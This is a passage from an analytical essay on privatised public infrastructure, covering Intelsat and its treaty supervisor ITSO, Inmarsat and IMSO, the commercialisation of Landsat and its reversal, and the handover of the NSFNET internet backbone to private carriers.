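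Serving lifeline countries seems to have cost Intelsat little. In 1997–98, INTELSAT service on all American international routes earned $263 million, of which $19 million came from routes that had no other carrier. Intelsat's competitors paid nothing toward serving these countries, whereas every interstate carrier in the American telephone system pays into a fund for customers who are expensive to serve. Katkin worried that rivals might take the profitable routes and leave Intelsat with the rest, but concluded that the burden was too small to endanger the company.

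The last lifeline contracts expired in 2019. ITSO's members still have a core principle about lifeline customers, but no contract now guarantees those customers a particular price.

### The positions the members did not give to Intelsat

The members passed the "common heritage" registrations to the United States and Britain rather than to the company. The two countries license the company to use the orbital positions and frequencies. Intelsat's *Request for Commission Action* (2020) lists 23 positions with common heritage frequencies.

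INTELSAT's Board of Governors used fourteen criteria to choose these two countries. They included political stability and experience at the International Telecommunication Union, as well as tax efficiency and flexible corporate governance rules, but none concerned lifeline countries.

In 2006 ITSO asked the FCC to link the licences for these positions to the core principles. Two years later the FCC attached two conditions. Intelsat had to remain a party to the Public Services Agreement, and for licensing purposes nobody could succeed it under the treaty without accepting the same obligations. ITSO had also wanted a lien on certain satellites, a letter of credit or a third-party guarantee in case Intelsat went bankrupt, but the FCC's conditions included none of these.

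In 2007 the Assembly approved a treaty amendment to address the same danger. Under the amendment, if the company goes bankrupt, gives up common heritage frequencies or misuses them, the United States and Britain may license those frequencies only to operators that have signed a public services agreement with ITSO. The amendment did not come into force until January 2017.

ITSO can therefore say who ought to use the positions, but it depends on two governments to act. An operator that stops using a frequency can lose the registration after three years, but ITSO has lacked the budget to monitor the registrations itself and has relied on friendly member states for help. African members hold 45 of the Assembly's 149 seats, the most of any region, but control none of the positions. They proposed that each of ITSO's five regions should have its own state to hold registrations. ITSO's legal adviser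 answered that this would require another treaty amendment, since the existing registrations can move only if the state holding them leaves ITSO.

### Katkin's forecast and the bankruptcy

In 2005 Katkin predicted that the duties to lifeline customers would survive if Intelsat went bankrupt. He argued that the lifeline contracts resembled leases, and that whoever buys a bankrupt landlord's building normally has to keep the tenants. Even if a court treated the agreements as ordinary contracts, an insolvent Intelsat could still honour them, because they required it only to supply capacity, not to pay anyone. The FCC would also have to approve any transfer of licences, and he thought it should refuse a buyer that would not keep the commitments.

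By the time Intelsat filed for bankruptcy in May 2020, no lifeline contracts remained on which to test the first two arguments. The Public Services Agreement did remain, and it required Intelsat to fund ITSO's budget.

Intelsat also argued that it could reject the Public Services Agreement, an argument Katkin had not dealt with. American bankruptcy law allows a bankrupt company, with the court's approval, to reject an "executory" contract, one under which both sides still have duties to perform. Intelsat maintained that the agreement was executory. The rule Katkin relied on stops other parties from ending a contract because the company is bankrupt, but it does not stop the company from rejecting the contract itself. In ITSO's view, rejection would have freed Intelsat from the core principles as well as from paying for its supervisor.

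ITSO disputes that the agreement is executory. It says the agreement came out of a political settlement and only the member states can end it, by ending the treaty. In a legal analysis for the members, ITSO (2026) adds that it would have to keep performing its duties even if the company performed none, so the two sets of duties are not an exchange. This argument is reasonable, but the question was never settled in this bankruptcy, and ITSO evidently does not consider its position safe, because it is still preparing its case for the next one.

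The bankruptcy also interrupted ITSO's attempt to enforce the agreement, which sends disputes to arbitration. Space Intel Report, a trade publication, reported that ITSO had been seeking its 2020 and 2021 funding from Intelsat at the International Chamber of Commerce since November 2019. The Chamber issued an interim order against Intelsat in March 2020. Two months later the bankruptcy halted the case, and ITSO never obtained a final award. Some member states advanced ITSO money to keep it going, which it still owed them in October 2025.

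The duties survived, as Katkin had forecast. In February 2022 the FCC's *Order* (2022) approved Intelsat's exit from bankruptcy and recorded that the Public Services Agreement remained in effect and that Intelsat would not reject it. Katkin's point about the FCC probably explains why. The licence conditions required Intelsat to remain a party to the agreement, and a satellite company has good reason not to risk its licences.

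But the FCC refused to help with the dispute over money. The chair of ITSO's Assembly had complained that since June 2021 Intelsat had offered too little funding, on "totally unacceptable" terms. The FCC replied that its licence conditions were not a way to enforce the agreement and that it did not intervene in contract disputes. It could act if Intelsat broke those conditions, for instance by leaving the agreement. If Intelsat stayed in and paid too little, ITSO would have to return to arbitration and pay for it with whatever money it had.

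### Who pays the supervisor

For its first twelve years, ITSO paid its expenses from assets that the members had held back from the sale. Since 2013 the company it supervises has funded it, and the Director General and the company's chief executive set the amount by good-faith agreement. In Grant and Keohane's list of accountability mechanisms, funders discipline the bodies they pay for. Here the funder is the supervised company, so it can discipline its own supervisor.

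The system worked for a while. ITSO and Intelsat concluded two three-year funding agreements that lasted until 2019, but Intelsat then declined to continue them, and ITSO says it does not know why. In the 2025 working paper, ITSO says that Intelsat then ignored the agreement's formula and paid an arbitrary amount, below the budget approved by the Assembly. In July 2025 Intelsat began to pay in monthly instalments, which made planning harder still. The contract is vague about what information Intelsat must supply, and ITSO says that the company stopped honouring an earlier understanding on the subject. There are no penalties for breaching the core principles. Arbitration is the only remedy, and the contract allowed for only one refill of ITSO's dispute fund. In 2013 the two sides reset the fund at about $620,000, but ITSO agreed that Intelsat need not top it up until a dispute arose, so Intelsat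 had to pay only when ITSO began arbitration in late 2019.

This is ITSO's account, and ITSO was asking for more money. Intelsat denied having any duty to fund expensive trips to Davos, among other costs it considered unwarranted, according to Advanced Television's *Intelsat vs ITSO court hearing delayed* (2020). Intelsat told the FCC in 2021 that funding was a matter for negotiation and that it had never failed to comply with the core principles in twenty years.

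Intelsat had already gone further in its November 2020 request to the FCC, arguing that ITSO had done its job. The treaty guaranteed only twelve years of supervision, and four of ITSO's six supervisory tasks concerned lifeline contracts that no longer existed. In 2001 about 92 per cent of the world's people had no internet access, but by 2018 most people had it. The United States, Canada, Denmark, the Netherlands and Britain had been calling for an end to ITSO for nearly a decade. Intelsat said that if the members closed ITSO, it would accept a licence condition requiring it to maintain global coverage and access without discrimination, which the FCC would enforce directly.

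The offer is worth considering because the FCC can take action against a licence, while ITSO cannot even impose a fine. ITSO's complaints are about money and information, and its working paper does not name any country that lost service. A customer who cares only about being connected could be better served by one regulator with enforcement powers than by an assembly without them.

But other governments would have lost their place in the arrangement. A minister from Chad can vote in the Assembly and ask the Director General to investigate, but would be a foreign petitioner at the FCC. The proposed condition also left out lifeline customers. Intelsat's clean record is less impressive than it looks, because the coverage duty was easy to meet and the two sides disagreed about what information ITSO needed to check compliance with the others.

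Intelsat expected the members to consider closing ITSO in 2021, with the support of ITSO's own staff, but ITSO still exists. Katkin had explained that closing it would be difficult because termination needs two thirds of the states present and voting, and enough countries qualified for lifeline protection to block it. The members had already voted in 2012 to continue ITSO for another eight years.

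I would have expected the same majority to pay for the organization it wanted to keep.

 

Yet membership remains free. Modest dues from the 149 member states could probably support such a small staff and end ITSO's dependence on Intelsat. The members vote for supervision but let Intelsat pay for it, which suggests that many of them value ITSO only slightly.

### What SES has accepted

SES took over these obligations when it bought Intelsat in July 2025. The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) approved the purchase. According to ITSO's *DG Contribution on Updates to the Recommendations from the Working Group* (2025), the FCC confirmed that SES would be fully subject to the treaty obligations, the Public Services Agreement and the licence conditions. As of October 2025, ITSO was still waiting for Britain to confirm the same for the positions it holds. By February 2026, ITSO's *Informe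 de la Directora General sobre el Convenio de Financiamiento* (2026) was referring to SES as the company under the agreement.

SES has therefore inherited the old terms, including the weak ones. ITSO wants it to commit to several years of funding at a time, help repay the debts from the bankruptcy, cover the cost of future arbitration and perhaps accept financial penalties. ITSO's *Tentative Agenda* (2025) listed possible revisions to the agreement for the Assembly's meeting in autumn 2026, but the Assembly cannot amend the agreement without SES's consent. As a public company, SES has disclosure duties that Intelsat did not have after its bankruptcy, and ITSO thinks these may reduce the dispute over information.

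ITSO also hopes to make the relationship less supervisory and more cooperative, and describes itself as a potential "major asset for the operator". This is understandable after six years of fighting over its budget. But if ITSO has to be useful to SES to get paid, it will find it harder to be the kind of forum Bovens had in mind, one that can judge SES and make it face consequences.

### Inmarsat and calls for help at sea

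Inmarsat began as a treaty organization providing satellite communications to ships. Its member states privatized it in 1999, two years before INTELSAT was privatized. Investment funds later bought it, and it now belongs to Viasat, an American satellite company. The member states left the International Mobile Satellite Organization (IMSO) in place as a supervisor. IMSO mainly oversees the Global Maritime Distress and Safety System, the network that ships use to call for help and receive safety warnings.

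IMSO may have more hold over its companies than ITSO does, mainly because they could lose their recognition as providers of distress services. International safety rules require larger ships to carry distress equipment, and the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, decides which satellite services qualify. Without that recognition, an operator cannot sell its service to shipowners as a way of meeting the rules. Customers can buy capacity from SES without ITSO's approval. The nearest equivalent is the licences for the common heritage positions, which the United States and Britain control.

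A distress service is also easier to judge than fair access to a satellite fleet, because ships and rescue services will notice a failure even if the operator doesn't disclose it.

IMSO has also stopped depending on a single company. It used to supervise only Inmarsat, much as ITSO supervises only SES. A threat to withdraw Inmarsat's recognition would have been hard to believe then, because ships had no other recognized satellite service. The International Maritime Organization has since recognized Iridium, an American company, and more recently BeiDou, the Chinese satellite system, and IMSO now oversees all three. Shipowners can now switch providers, which also makes IMSO's threats more credible. IMSO had to work out how to divide its costs among the operators, but according to ITSO, IMSO receives its money in full at the beginning of each year.

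ITSO holds up IMSO as a model, but it is also arguing for better terms of its own, and it gives no example of IMSO penalizing an operator. BeiDou belongs to the Chinese state, which a small treaty body may find much harder to discipline than a company. IMSO's supervision of distress calls gives shipping lines no say in what Inmarsat charges for ordinary calls, and its advantage may come largely from having been given less to do.

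The third such body, Eutelsat IGO, supervises the company that took over Europe's regional satellite system. It and the company have amended their public services agreement seven times since 2001, which ITSO attributes to a collaborative relationship. When ITSO's Director General proposed changes to its agreement with Intelsat in 2020, the Assembly deferred them to a later meeting. The seven amendments show that Eutelsat and its supervisor could agree, but they do not establish whether the company became more or less accountable. Eutelsat has since bought OneWeb, an operator of low-orbit satellites, and Eutelsat IGO now has to establish what an agreement about the old fleet means for OneWeb's satellites.

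## Landsat, a privatization that was reversed

Since 1972 the United States has recorded the world's land surface with the Landsat satellites. NASA builds and launches them, and the US Geological Survey (USGS) operates them and keeps the archive. Each satellite measures the ground in much the same way as the one before it, so a forester can compare this year's image with one from 1985 and see what has changed. In the 1980s the government handed a company the job of running the satellites and selling the images. In 1992 Congress voted to take the programme back, whereas the law on INTELSAT's sale barred the former owners from regaining control.

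### The contract with EOSAT

In the early 1980s the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the federal weather agency, ran Landsat and charged about $650 for a digital scene, an image roughly 180 kilometres across. The Reagan administration hoped a company could find more customers and eventually pay for its own satellites. Congress passed the Land Remote-Sensing Commercialization Act of 1984, and the next year the government signed a contract with the Earth Observation Satellite Company (EOSAT), a joint venture of Hughes Aircraft and RCA.

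Privatization gave EOSAT only limited control of Landsat. The company operated Landsat 4 and 5, but the government still owned both satellites, and EOSAT was to build Landsat 6 with a federal subsidy. It had to offer its images to every customer on the same terms. In 1992 the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of Congress, explained that the contract let EOSAT set prices for images from Landsats 1 to 6 but gave it no rights to Landsat 7.

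By the early 1990s EOSAT was charging as much as $4,400 a scene. Some of the increase reflected better images, since the newer instrument could resolve features 30 metres across instead of 80. But a university group that wanted to follow one forest through ten dates now needed $44,000, and being offered the same terms as other buyers didn't help if it couldn't find the money.

EOSAT controlled the prices, but the government kept paying to operate the satellites, so taxpayers still carried much of the cost. In 1989 NOAA ran out of money for operations and told EOSAT to prepare to switch the satellites off. Only emergency funding kept them running.

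### Why selling the images did not pay

Nearly all of Landsat's cost comes before anyone has an image to sell. By fiscal year 2021, NASA had spent $699 million on Landsat 9 and USGS more than $120 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Landsat 9 and the Future of the Sustainable Land Imaging Program*. To recover that $819 million over ten years by selling 25,000 scenes a year, the record before the images became free, a company would have to charge about $3,300 a scene, not counting the cost of operating the satellite. If half the customers stopped buying, the price would have to double. Yet one more copy costs almost nothing to supply, so the price would keep images from researchers whom the company could have served at almost no extra cost.

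Software companies and film studios have similar costs, but they can spread them over millions of customers. Landsat had few customers, mostly federal agencies, their contractors and universities with federal funding. Geospatial World, a trade magazine, reports that at the peak in 2001 the government sold 51 or 52 Landsat scenes a day and earned only $4.5 to $5 million a year. At that year's official price of $600 a scene, those sales would have brought in about $11 million, so some buyers probably paid less. Either sum is tiny compared with the cost of a satellite.

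EOSAT may have started too early. Williamson (1997), in *The Landsat Legacy*, concluded that information technology, including powerful personal computers and mapping software, was one of the main forces behind the growing market for images of the Earth. Few potential customers had such tools in 1985. This reasonably defends the idea of a commercial market, but EOSAT's fixed costs were too high for it to wait a decade for customers without a subsidy.

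### How Congress took it back

In the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992, Congress found that full commercialization could not be achieved in the foreseeable future, but kept it as a long-term goal. The Act moved responsibility for the programme from NOAA to NASA and the Defense Department, beginning with Landsat 7. It also limited the price of Landsat 7 images to the cost of fulfilling a customer's request.

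Congress still supported private enterprise. In his *Statement on Signing the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act*, President Bush (1992) presented the low price as a way to expand the market and praised the Act for simplifying the licensing of private satellites. Companies lost their claim to future Landsat satellites, but the simpler licensing made it easier for them to launch their own. The Act also reserved "value-added" services, such as turning raw images into crop forecasts, for private firms.

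Public ownership was probably the main reason the reversal was possible. The government had never sold Landsat 4 and 5, so it did not have to buy them back, and EOSAT had no claim on Landsat 7. Federal funding had also continued throughout, so agencies still had the staff and budgets to run the programme. EOSAT's position weakened further in 1993, when Landsat 6 failed to reach orbit.

Landsat also had powerful users. American forces had relied on its images for maps during the 1991 Gulf War, and scientists needed an unbroken record to study changes in the climate. The military's support helped pass the law, but the Defense Department soon withdrew from Landsat 7 and left NASA to build it. These users might have won a new programme even if EOSAT had owned everything, but they would also have had to persuade Congress to pay for the old satellites and images.

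The reversal was slow. EOSAT's successor kept the commercial rights to images from Landsat 4 and 5 until 2001, nine years after the Act.

### From $600 to nothing

Landsat 7 went into orbit in 1999, and USGS sold its images for $600 each. In January 2008, Barbara Ryan of USGS and Michael Freilich of NASA signed a policy paper proposing to give the images away. USGS announced the change that April and opened the whole archive over the following months.

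The table uses approximate official prices for the earlier years. Its annual figures come from *Opening the archive* (Wulder and colleagues, 2012) and USGS's *Opening Landsat Archive Helped Realize Its True Value*. Both give 2001 as the record year before free access, so the 2001 figure is an upper limit for the years before it.

| Period | Price of a scene | Digital scenes distributed in a year |
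|---|---|---|
| NOAA, early 1980s | About $650 | Fewer than 25,000 |
| EOSAT, early 1990s | Up to about $4,400 | Fewer than 25,000 |
| USGS, 2001 | $600 | About 25,000 |
| USGS, fiscal year 2009 | Free | More than 1 million |
| USGS, 2010 | Free | About 2.5 million |

Distribution therefore grew a hundredfold between 2001 and 2010. Some of that growth would have happened anyway as computers and internet connections improved, and Wulder and colleagues attribute part of it to better methods of analysis. People also download free images they never open. But the increase came very soon after the images became free, and the number of scientific papers citing Landsat rose as well. Tom Loveland, a former chief scientist at the USGS archive, said people began using "the data they needed, not the data they could afford".

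Free access also saved USGS some money. In *NLI Fees and Landsat Data Products*, USGS explains that free access let it scrap an old billing system and stop retrieving images by hand, which cut the cost of distributing a scene from dollars to pennies. The fee it is allowed to charge is now so small that collecting it would cost more than sending the image.

In *Landsat Milestone One Hundred Million Downloads* (2020), USGS estimated the economic benefit to users at $3.45 billion a year. USGS depends on Congress for its budget, so it has an interest in reporting a large number, and a benefit to users is not revenue. Still, even a tenth of that sum would be far more than Landsat ever earned from sales.

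### Whether free images drive out companies

A company that wants to sell images like Landsat's has to compete with a government that charges nothing. If investors stay away for that reason, the public may miss out on better or cheaper satellites. Free access also means that American taxpayers fund the same images for a foreign mining company as for an American school.

The evidence on whether free data crowds out private companies is inconclusive. The National Geospatial Advisory Committee's *Landsat Future Missions Recommendations Paper*, which outside advisers wrote for the government in 2018, found that companies had concentrated on sharper and more frequent images than the free programmes provided. This could mean that free data leaves plenty of room for business, or that it drove companies away from Landsat's part of the market.

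The EOSAT years are a better test of whether high prices for public images attract competitors. Landsat images were expensive then, yet no American company launched its own land-imaging satellite. The test is imperfect, though, because the licensing rules of the time may have kept competitors out.

Free data also helps companies. Some use it to calibrate their own satellites, as the Kiowa County Press reports in *Trump's proposed satellite cuts raise questions about the fate of EROS*, and others build products from it. Free Landsat images probably discourage firms from selling close substitutes while lowering costs for firms that sell something else. Nobody seems to know how much they discourage the sale of substitutes.

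### Many users, the same few decision-makers

Landsat's new users had no vote on the free-data policy. Ryan and Freilich signed the paper, and then USGS, the Interior Department, the White House and its budget office, and Congress agreed to it. They could also have reversed it. In 2018 the Interior Department considered charging for images again. Members of the programme's science team, including Scambos and colleagues (2019) in *Benefits of the free and open Landsat data policy*, defended free access. The images stayed free, but that was the department's decision.

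Landsat's return to government control improved accountability to Congress. EOSAT had set prices itself under a contract, whereas the officials who now set them must go to Congress for money every year. American users can at least vote for the members of Congress who question those officials. A hydrologist in Nepal can download the entire archive but has nobody to complain to, so Landsat comes much closer to Grant and Keohane's delegation model of accountability than to their participation model.

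Some Landsat users can switch to Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, which also provide free images and most of whose measurements are very similar to Landsat's. But according to the National Geospatial Advisory Committee, only Landsat measured surface heat at a moderate level of detail, so users who depend on those measurements cannot switch.

### Plans to commercialize Landsat again

USGS and NASA had planned to replace the current satellites with three new ones, called Landsat Next, and in 2024 NASA chose Raytheon to build the instruments. In May 2025 the Trump administration asked Congress for money to restructure the mission while NASA looked for something cheaper. By July NASA was already basing its plans on that request without congressional approval, as NASA Watch complained in *NASA Prepares To Gut Its Landsat Capabilities* (2025). Roy and colleagues wrote to a scientific journal to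 alert other users that a decision was pending (*The next Landsat mission turning point*, 2026).

NASA and USGS asked a Mission Alternatives Assessment Team (2025) to compare ten designs. The team found that companies had made real progress but that "no combination of providers meets all Landsat requirements". The companies' satellites could not calibrate themselves, and the government would probably have to combine measurements from several companies, taken at different times. One option was to sell a government instrument to a company, but the team questioned whether this was feasible and could be done in time. Only two options met the budget, schedule and performance requirements at low risk: a single set of instruments with a second in storage, or a single set plus investment in commercial satellites.

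The agencies settled on one satellite, Landsat 10, which they expect to launch in 2031. According to USGS's *NASA Releases Landsat 10 Spacecraft Request for Proposal*, it will take 18 days to cover the globe. Landsat 8 and 9 together cover it in eight days.

In April 2026 the Office of Management and Budget's *Budget of the U.S. Government for Fiscal Year 2027* called Landsat 10 the "final Government satellite" and requested $109 million for a phased move to a commercial solution. The administration also asked to cut the whole USGS budget by 37 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Geological Survey (USGS)* (2026). Congress had refused a similar cut the year before. But for NASA's share of the programme, House appropriators approved $110 million, almost exactly what the administration had requested, under the old name of Landsat Next, according to SpacePolicyOnline.com's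 *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*.

In August the agencies showed companies a plan, *Sustainable Land Imaging (SLI) Commercial Transition* (2026). They want to make all or most Landsat products from commercial data by 2035 at the latest. They would start with local trials in 2027 and 2028, buy some finished products from 2029, and review in 2031 whether the market can supply the rest. In October NASA gave EarthDaily, a company, a $3 million order to test its data against Landsat's standards (Faleti, 2026, *EarthDaily Secures $3 Million NASA Task Order to Advance Landsat Integration*).

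This plan is close to the reverse of the EOSAT contract.

| | EOSAT contract | Since 2008 | Plan for 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the working satellites | Government | Government | Mostly companies |
| Who sets the price to users | EOSAT | Government | Government |
| What users pay | Up to about $4,400 a scene | Nothing | Nothing for basic images and some finished products |

The new plan is better for users than the old contract. Basic images would remain free, and several competing suppliers could provide sharper and more frequent images than a single government satellite. The agencies have also asked users for comments but have not given them a role in making decisions. NASA's *Sustainable Land Imaging (SLI) Commercial Transition Initiative* promises only that their input will "help inform" the work.

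The government would risk giving up what made the 1992 reversal easy. It would keep the archive but depend on companies for new images. If only one company could meet Landsat's standards, it could raise its price to the government, and agencies would have to pay more, reduce their coverage or build a satellite again.

A replacement satellite would take years to build. NASA chose the maker of Landsat 10's instruments seven years before the planned launch. If the 2031 review went badly and the agencies started over at the same pace, the replacement would launch in 2038, two years after the end of Landsat 10's five-year design life. A spare set of instruments would shorten the wait, and Landsat satellites often outlast their design lives. Landsat 5 worked for almost 29 years, although no one had planned for it to last that long.

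## The internet backbone and the firms that inherited it

The internet consists of many thousands of networks that have agreed to exchange data. A university or household connects to a nearby network, and its messages to distant networks usually cross a backbone, a high-capacity, long-distance network that links smaller ones. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal research agency, funded the main backbone in the United States, NSFNET, from 1986 to 1995, then shut it down and left the work to private carriers. Unlike INTELSAT's members, the NSF sold no assets, secured no public service obligation from the carriers and left no body to supervise them.

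### A public network on private lines

NSFNET began as a slow link between a handful of supercomputer centres, and by mid-1987 it could not keep up with the traffic. The NSF asked for bids to build and run a faster network. Kesan and Shah (2001), in *Fool Us Once Shame on You—Fool Us Twice Shame on Us*, report that the NSF received six bids and rejected three as technically inadequate. It then chose the cheapest of the rest, at $14 million against $25 million and $40 million, although that bid did not have the highest technical score.

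Merit, a consortium of Michigan universities, won with IBM and the telephone company MCI as partners. IBM promised $10 million in equipment and services, the State of Michigan offered $5 million, and MCI discounted its lines by another $5 million. The companies wanted experience in return. Merit's final report, *NSFNET*, explains that IBM had trouble connecting its large computers to campus networks, which mostly used TCP/IP, the rules for exchanging data that became the internet's standard. MCI was known for carrying voice calls and wanted to learn about carrying data.

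The NSF paid for the backbone, and universities connected to it through regional networks. NSF grants helped universities join, but after two years a campus had to pay $20,000 to $50,000 itself for a fast connection. The backbone linked 217 networks in July 1988 and more than 50,000 when it closed.

MCI supplied the lines, and IBM supplied the routers and software. The NSF controlled the backbone by paying for the service and setting its rules, so it had much less to take back than Congress did with Landsat, whose satellites the government still owned.

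One of those rules limited the backbone to traffic that supported research and education. Lexis, a legal database, could serve law students over NSFNET but not the lawyers at Apple. Businesses that feared breaking the rule turned to commercial networks such as PSI, which two founders of New York's non-profit regional network had started in 1989. The NSF had expected the rule to encourage such companies. In 1991 PSI and two others, UUNET and CERFnet, agreed to exchange traffic at their own meeting point, the Commercial Internet Exchange (CIX). Private companies were therefore competing to provide backbone service four years before the handover was complete, but they could not sell businesses access to the universities and laboratories on NSFNET.

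### The permission that nobody announced

In June 1990 Merit, IBM and MCI told the NSF that they were forming a non-profit company, soon named Advanced Network Services (ANS), to run the backbone as their subcontractor. Stephen Wolff, who headed the NSF's networking division, agreed by letter on 10 September and added that ANS could connect commercial users. A week later the partners announced the new company, but neither they nor the NSF mentioned that it could connect commercial users.

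ANS then ran two networks, NSFNET and ANSnet, over the same lines, so congestion on one slowed the other. The research rule applied only to NSFNET. In May 1991 ANS created a for-profit subsidiary, ANS CO+RE, to sell commercial access, and the subsidiary found its first customer in September. The rest of the industry saw Wolff's letter only after a competitor asked for the documents.

*U.S. Said to Play Favorites in Promoting Nationwide Computer Network*, a news story from December 1991, quotes a furious William Schrader, the head of PSI: "It's like taking a federal park and giving it to Kmart." The comparison is a little unfair, since the lines had never been public property and Wolff's letter required commercial users to pay at least the full average cost of their connections. But federal money had brought the universities and laboratories online, and ANS was now the only company that could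 sell businesses access to them.

ANS protected this position by refusing CIX's standard terms for exchanging traffic. It connected to CIX provisionally in June 1992, after a congressional hearing, and joined formally in February 1994. Kesan and Shah say the obstruction lasted almost four years, but that seems too long, because CIX's members could exchange traffic with ANS's customers less than two years after Wolff's letter. Even that delay gave ANS a long head start in such a fast-growing market.

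It is unclear how much ANS contributed in return. ANS often claimed to have contributed twice as much to the backbone as the NSF had. Gordon Cook, an independent reporter, examined its tax filings and found that on the most generous reading ANS had contributed 4 per cent more than the government, but on a stricter reading it had made a profit. ANS also expected most of its customers to come from the regional networks, which the NSF was also subsidizing.

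After the hearing, Congress asked the NSF's Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, to investigate. The March 1993 report criticized the NSF for failing to announce that it had permitted commercial use. The NSF had kept so few records that investigators had to reconstruct its reasons from interviews two years later, and they found no sign that anyone had reviewed Wolff's decision. But they also found no evidence that commercial use was a mistake in itself. More customers could mean wider connections for researchers, which was part of the NSF's purpose.

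This was accountability in Bovens's sense. Competitors complained, Congress questioned the NSF in public, an investigator obtained the records that existed, and the agency accepted the findings and changed how it worked. This was possible because a public agency was still responsible for the backbone.

### Four meeting points in place of one backbone

Hardly anyone in Washington opposed private ownership. Both parties favoured it, and federal plans since the late 1980s had assumed it without explaining how to achieve it. Senator Daniel Inouye came closest to dissenting when he proposed a public service obligation that would have reserved a share of network capacity for non-commercial use, but the proposal failed quickly.

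The NSF therefore had to work out the details. In March 1990 it held an invitation-only workshop at Harvard with about thirty people. A second workshop that November was open to anyone who paid $750 to $1,500. In June 1992 the NSF published a draft design and received more than 200 pages of comments, mainly from companies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, was the only public interest group to take part.

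The final design of May 1993 replaced the single backbone with several competing ones. The regional networks would each buy service from a commercial carrier, and the carriers would exchange traffic at network access points. The NSF chose Sprint to run the New York access point, MFS to run Washington's, Ameritech to run Chicago's and Pacific Bell to run California's. It also hired MCI to run a separate, very fast network for a small group of researchers. The regional networks all missed the October 1994 deadline but moved over the next six months, and the NSF shut NSFNET down on 30 April 1995. In August 1996 the NSF announced that it would stop sponsoring the access points.

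### Why connecting favoured the large

Kesan and Shah assumed that privatization was the right policy. They criticized the NSF for giving ANS commercial rights in the first stage without inviting bids or comments, when PSI, UUNET and Sprint might have wanted those rights. They blamed the NSF's original agreement with Merit, which had no terms on who could make commercial use of the network.

They thought the NSF had run the second stage fairly but had ignored two important comments. A NASA official had asked for minimum performance standards at the access points, and the EFF had asked for rules on interconnection, the terms on which carriers link their networks. The NSF adopted neither. It had consulted the commenters but was not accountable to them, because they had no means of making it answer them.

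Network effects create the need for an interconnection rule, because a network is worth more to each customer when it reaches more people. If two carriers serve 100 sites between them but don't interconnect, each carrier's customers can reach only the sites that carrier serves.

| | Sites it serves | Others a customer can reach if the carriers connect | If they do not | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
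| Large carrier | 90 | 99 | 89 | 10% |
| Small carrier | 10 | 99 | 9 | 91% |

If a large carrier and a small one disconnect, both sets of customers lose access to some sites, but the small carrier's customers lose access to nearly all of them. The small carrier will therefore pay the large one to stay connected, while the large one can wait. Two carriers with 50 sites each would lose equally, so neither could charge the other.

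Internet carriers originally exchanged traffic without payment, a practice called peering. In 1997 UUNET announced that it would no longer peer with networks much smaller than itself. Smaller networks began paying for connections, while the largest continued to exchange traffic for free. The big carriers often required secrecy about the terms and could end an agreement at short notice. Even Level 3, a well-funded newcomer with a modern fibre network, struggled to get peering agreements.

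The public access points were also a poor alternative. Sprint's backbone ran at 2.5 billion bits a second, but the fastest connection at the access point it managed ran at only 45 million. At busy times the public points lost between 10 and 40 per cent of data packets, according to InterNAP, a company that sold services for bypassing them. The large carriers connected to each other at private exchanges instead. By 2000 UUNET charged $875 per megabit of capacity, about twice what smaller backbones charged.

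UUNET argued in its defence that small networks and companies hosting websites were handing it traffic to carry over long distances on lines they had not paid for. Kesan and Shah also concede that better performance might justify some of the price difference, though they consider a factor of two excessive.

### Five carriers and two mergers

In 2000, five companies controlled 80 per cent of the internet's backbone. Kesan and Shah point out that there were also five major carriers in 1995, and that most of the five in 2000 had entered the market through acquisitions.

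| Major backbone in 1995 | Owner in 2000 |
|---|---|
| UUNET | MCI WorldCom |
| ANS | MCI WorldCom |
| MCI | Cable & Wireless |
| SprintLink | Sprint |
| BBN | Genuity (formerly GTE) |

The fifth company in 2000 was AT&T, which had combined its own fibre with IBM's network and CERFnet. ANS, the contractor at the centre of the original dispute, was by then part of the largest carrier.

Cable & Wireless owned MCI's old backbone because the US Justice Department and the European Union had made MCI sell its internet business in 1998 as a condition of merging with WorldCom, UUNET's owner. The merger would otherwise have combined two of the four largest backbones, and Kesan and Shah put the merged company's share of the internet at 70 per cent. The Justice Department feared that the company could raise its fees by threatening to cut rivals off, and UUNET's own chief executive admitted that a big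 network was "a huge barrier to entry for competitors".

MCI WorldCom then tried to buy Sprint. European regulators objected that the merged company would control most of the backbone, while American regulators worried mainly about long-distance telephone calls. The companies abandoned the deal in July 2000.

Merger control was thus a forum with real power, and it could act before customers suffered harm. But it applied only when one carrier wanted to buy another. The FCC did not treat backbones as telephone carriers, so they had no legal duty to connect with anyone. Its chairman, Reed Hundt, tried to bring the big companies together to discuss peering, but none came.

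### Rules for the next privatization

Kesan and Shah saw the same faults recurring as the government gave up the domain name system, the internet's directory of names. Their proposals were meant for that handover and any later one, as well as for the backbone:

1. Announce important decisions, record the reasons and take public comment first.
2. State in the original agreement who may use the technology commercially, during the contract and after it.
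3. Privatize only where rivals exist, and stop the incumbent contractor from obstructing them.
4. Require carriers to connect with one another on "fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory" terms, a standard that the economist Hal Varian had suggested, with an industry board to arbitrate disputes.
5. Prevent large carriers from using new technology to shut out small ones.

The fifth proposal concerned techniques that give some data priority, so that a video call does not wait behind e-mail. These techniques worked reliably only if one carrier controlled the whole route, which gave customers another reason to choose a large carrier.

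The first three would have cost little and would probably have prevented the trouble over ANS. Interconnection is harder because somebody has to decide on a fair price. Kesan and Shah themselves say that carriers could not yet accurately measure how much traffic they carried for each other. An arbitrator would have had to set prices without that information, and a mistake could have discouraged companies from building lines. A requirement to publish the terms and treat similar customers alike would have been much easier to enforce than a price.

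### The case that it worked

By 2000, thousands of companies were selling internet access, and more than 100 million Americans were online. The economist Shane Greenstein, whom Kesan and Shah cite as an opponent, concluded that the NSF "got it right, but they also got quite lucky". Kesan and Shah reply that he studied the companies selling access to the public, not the few backbones those companies depended on. Michael Kende, writing for the FCC in 2000, considered the backbones and thought competition made an interconnection rule unnecessary. Kesan and Shah object that he gave no evidence of this competition.

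Later evidence is more favorable to Kende. TeleGeography's *The State of the Network* (2026), an annual review by a telecommunications research firm, reports that the lowest price for carrying internet traffic in the most competitive cities was $0.05 a month per megabit per second in 2025. That price isn't directly comparable with UUNET's $875 because it is the best offer to buyers of very large connections, but even a customer paying twenty times as much would pay only $1 a month per megabit per second.

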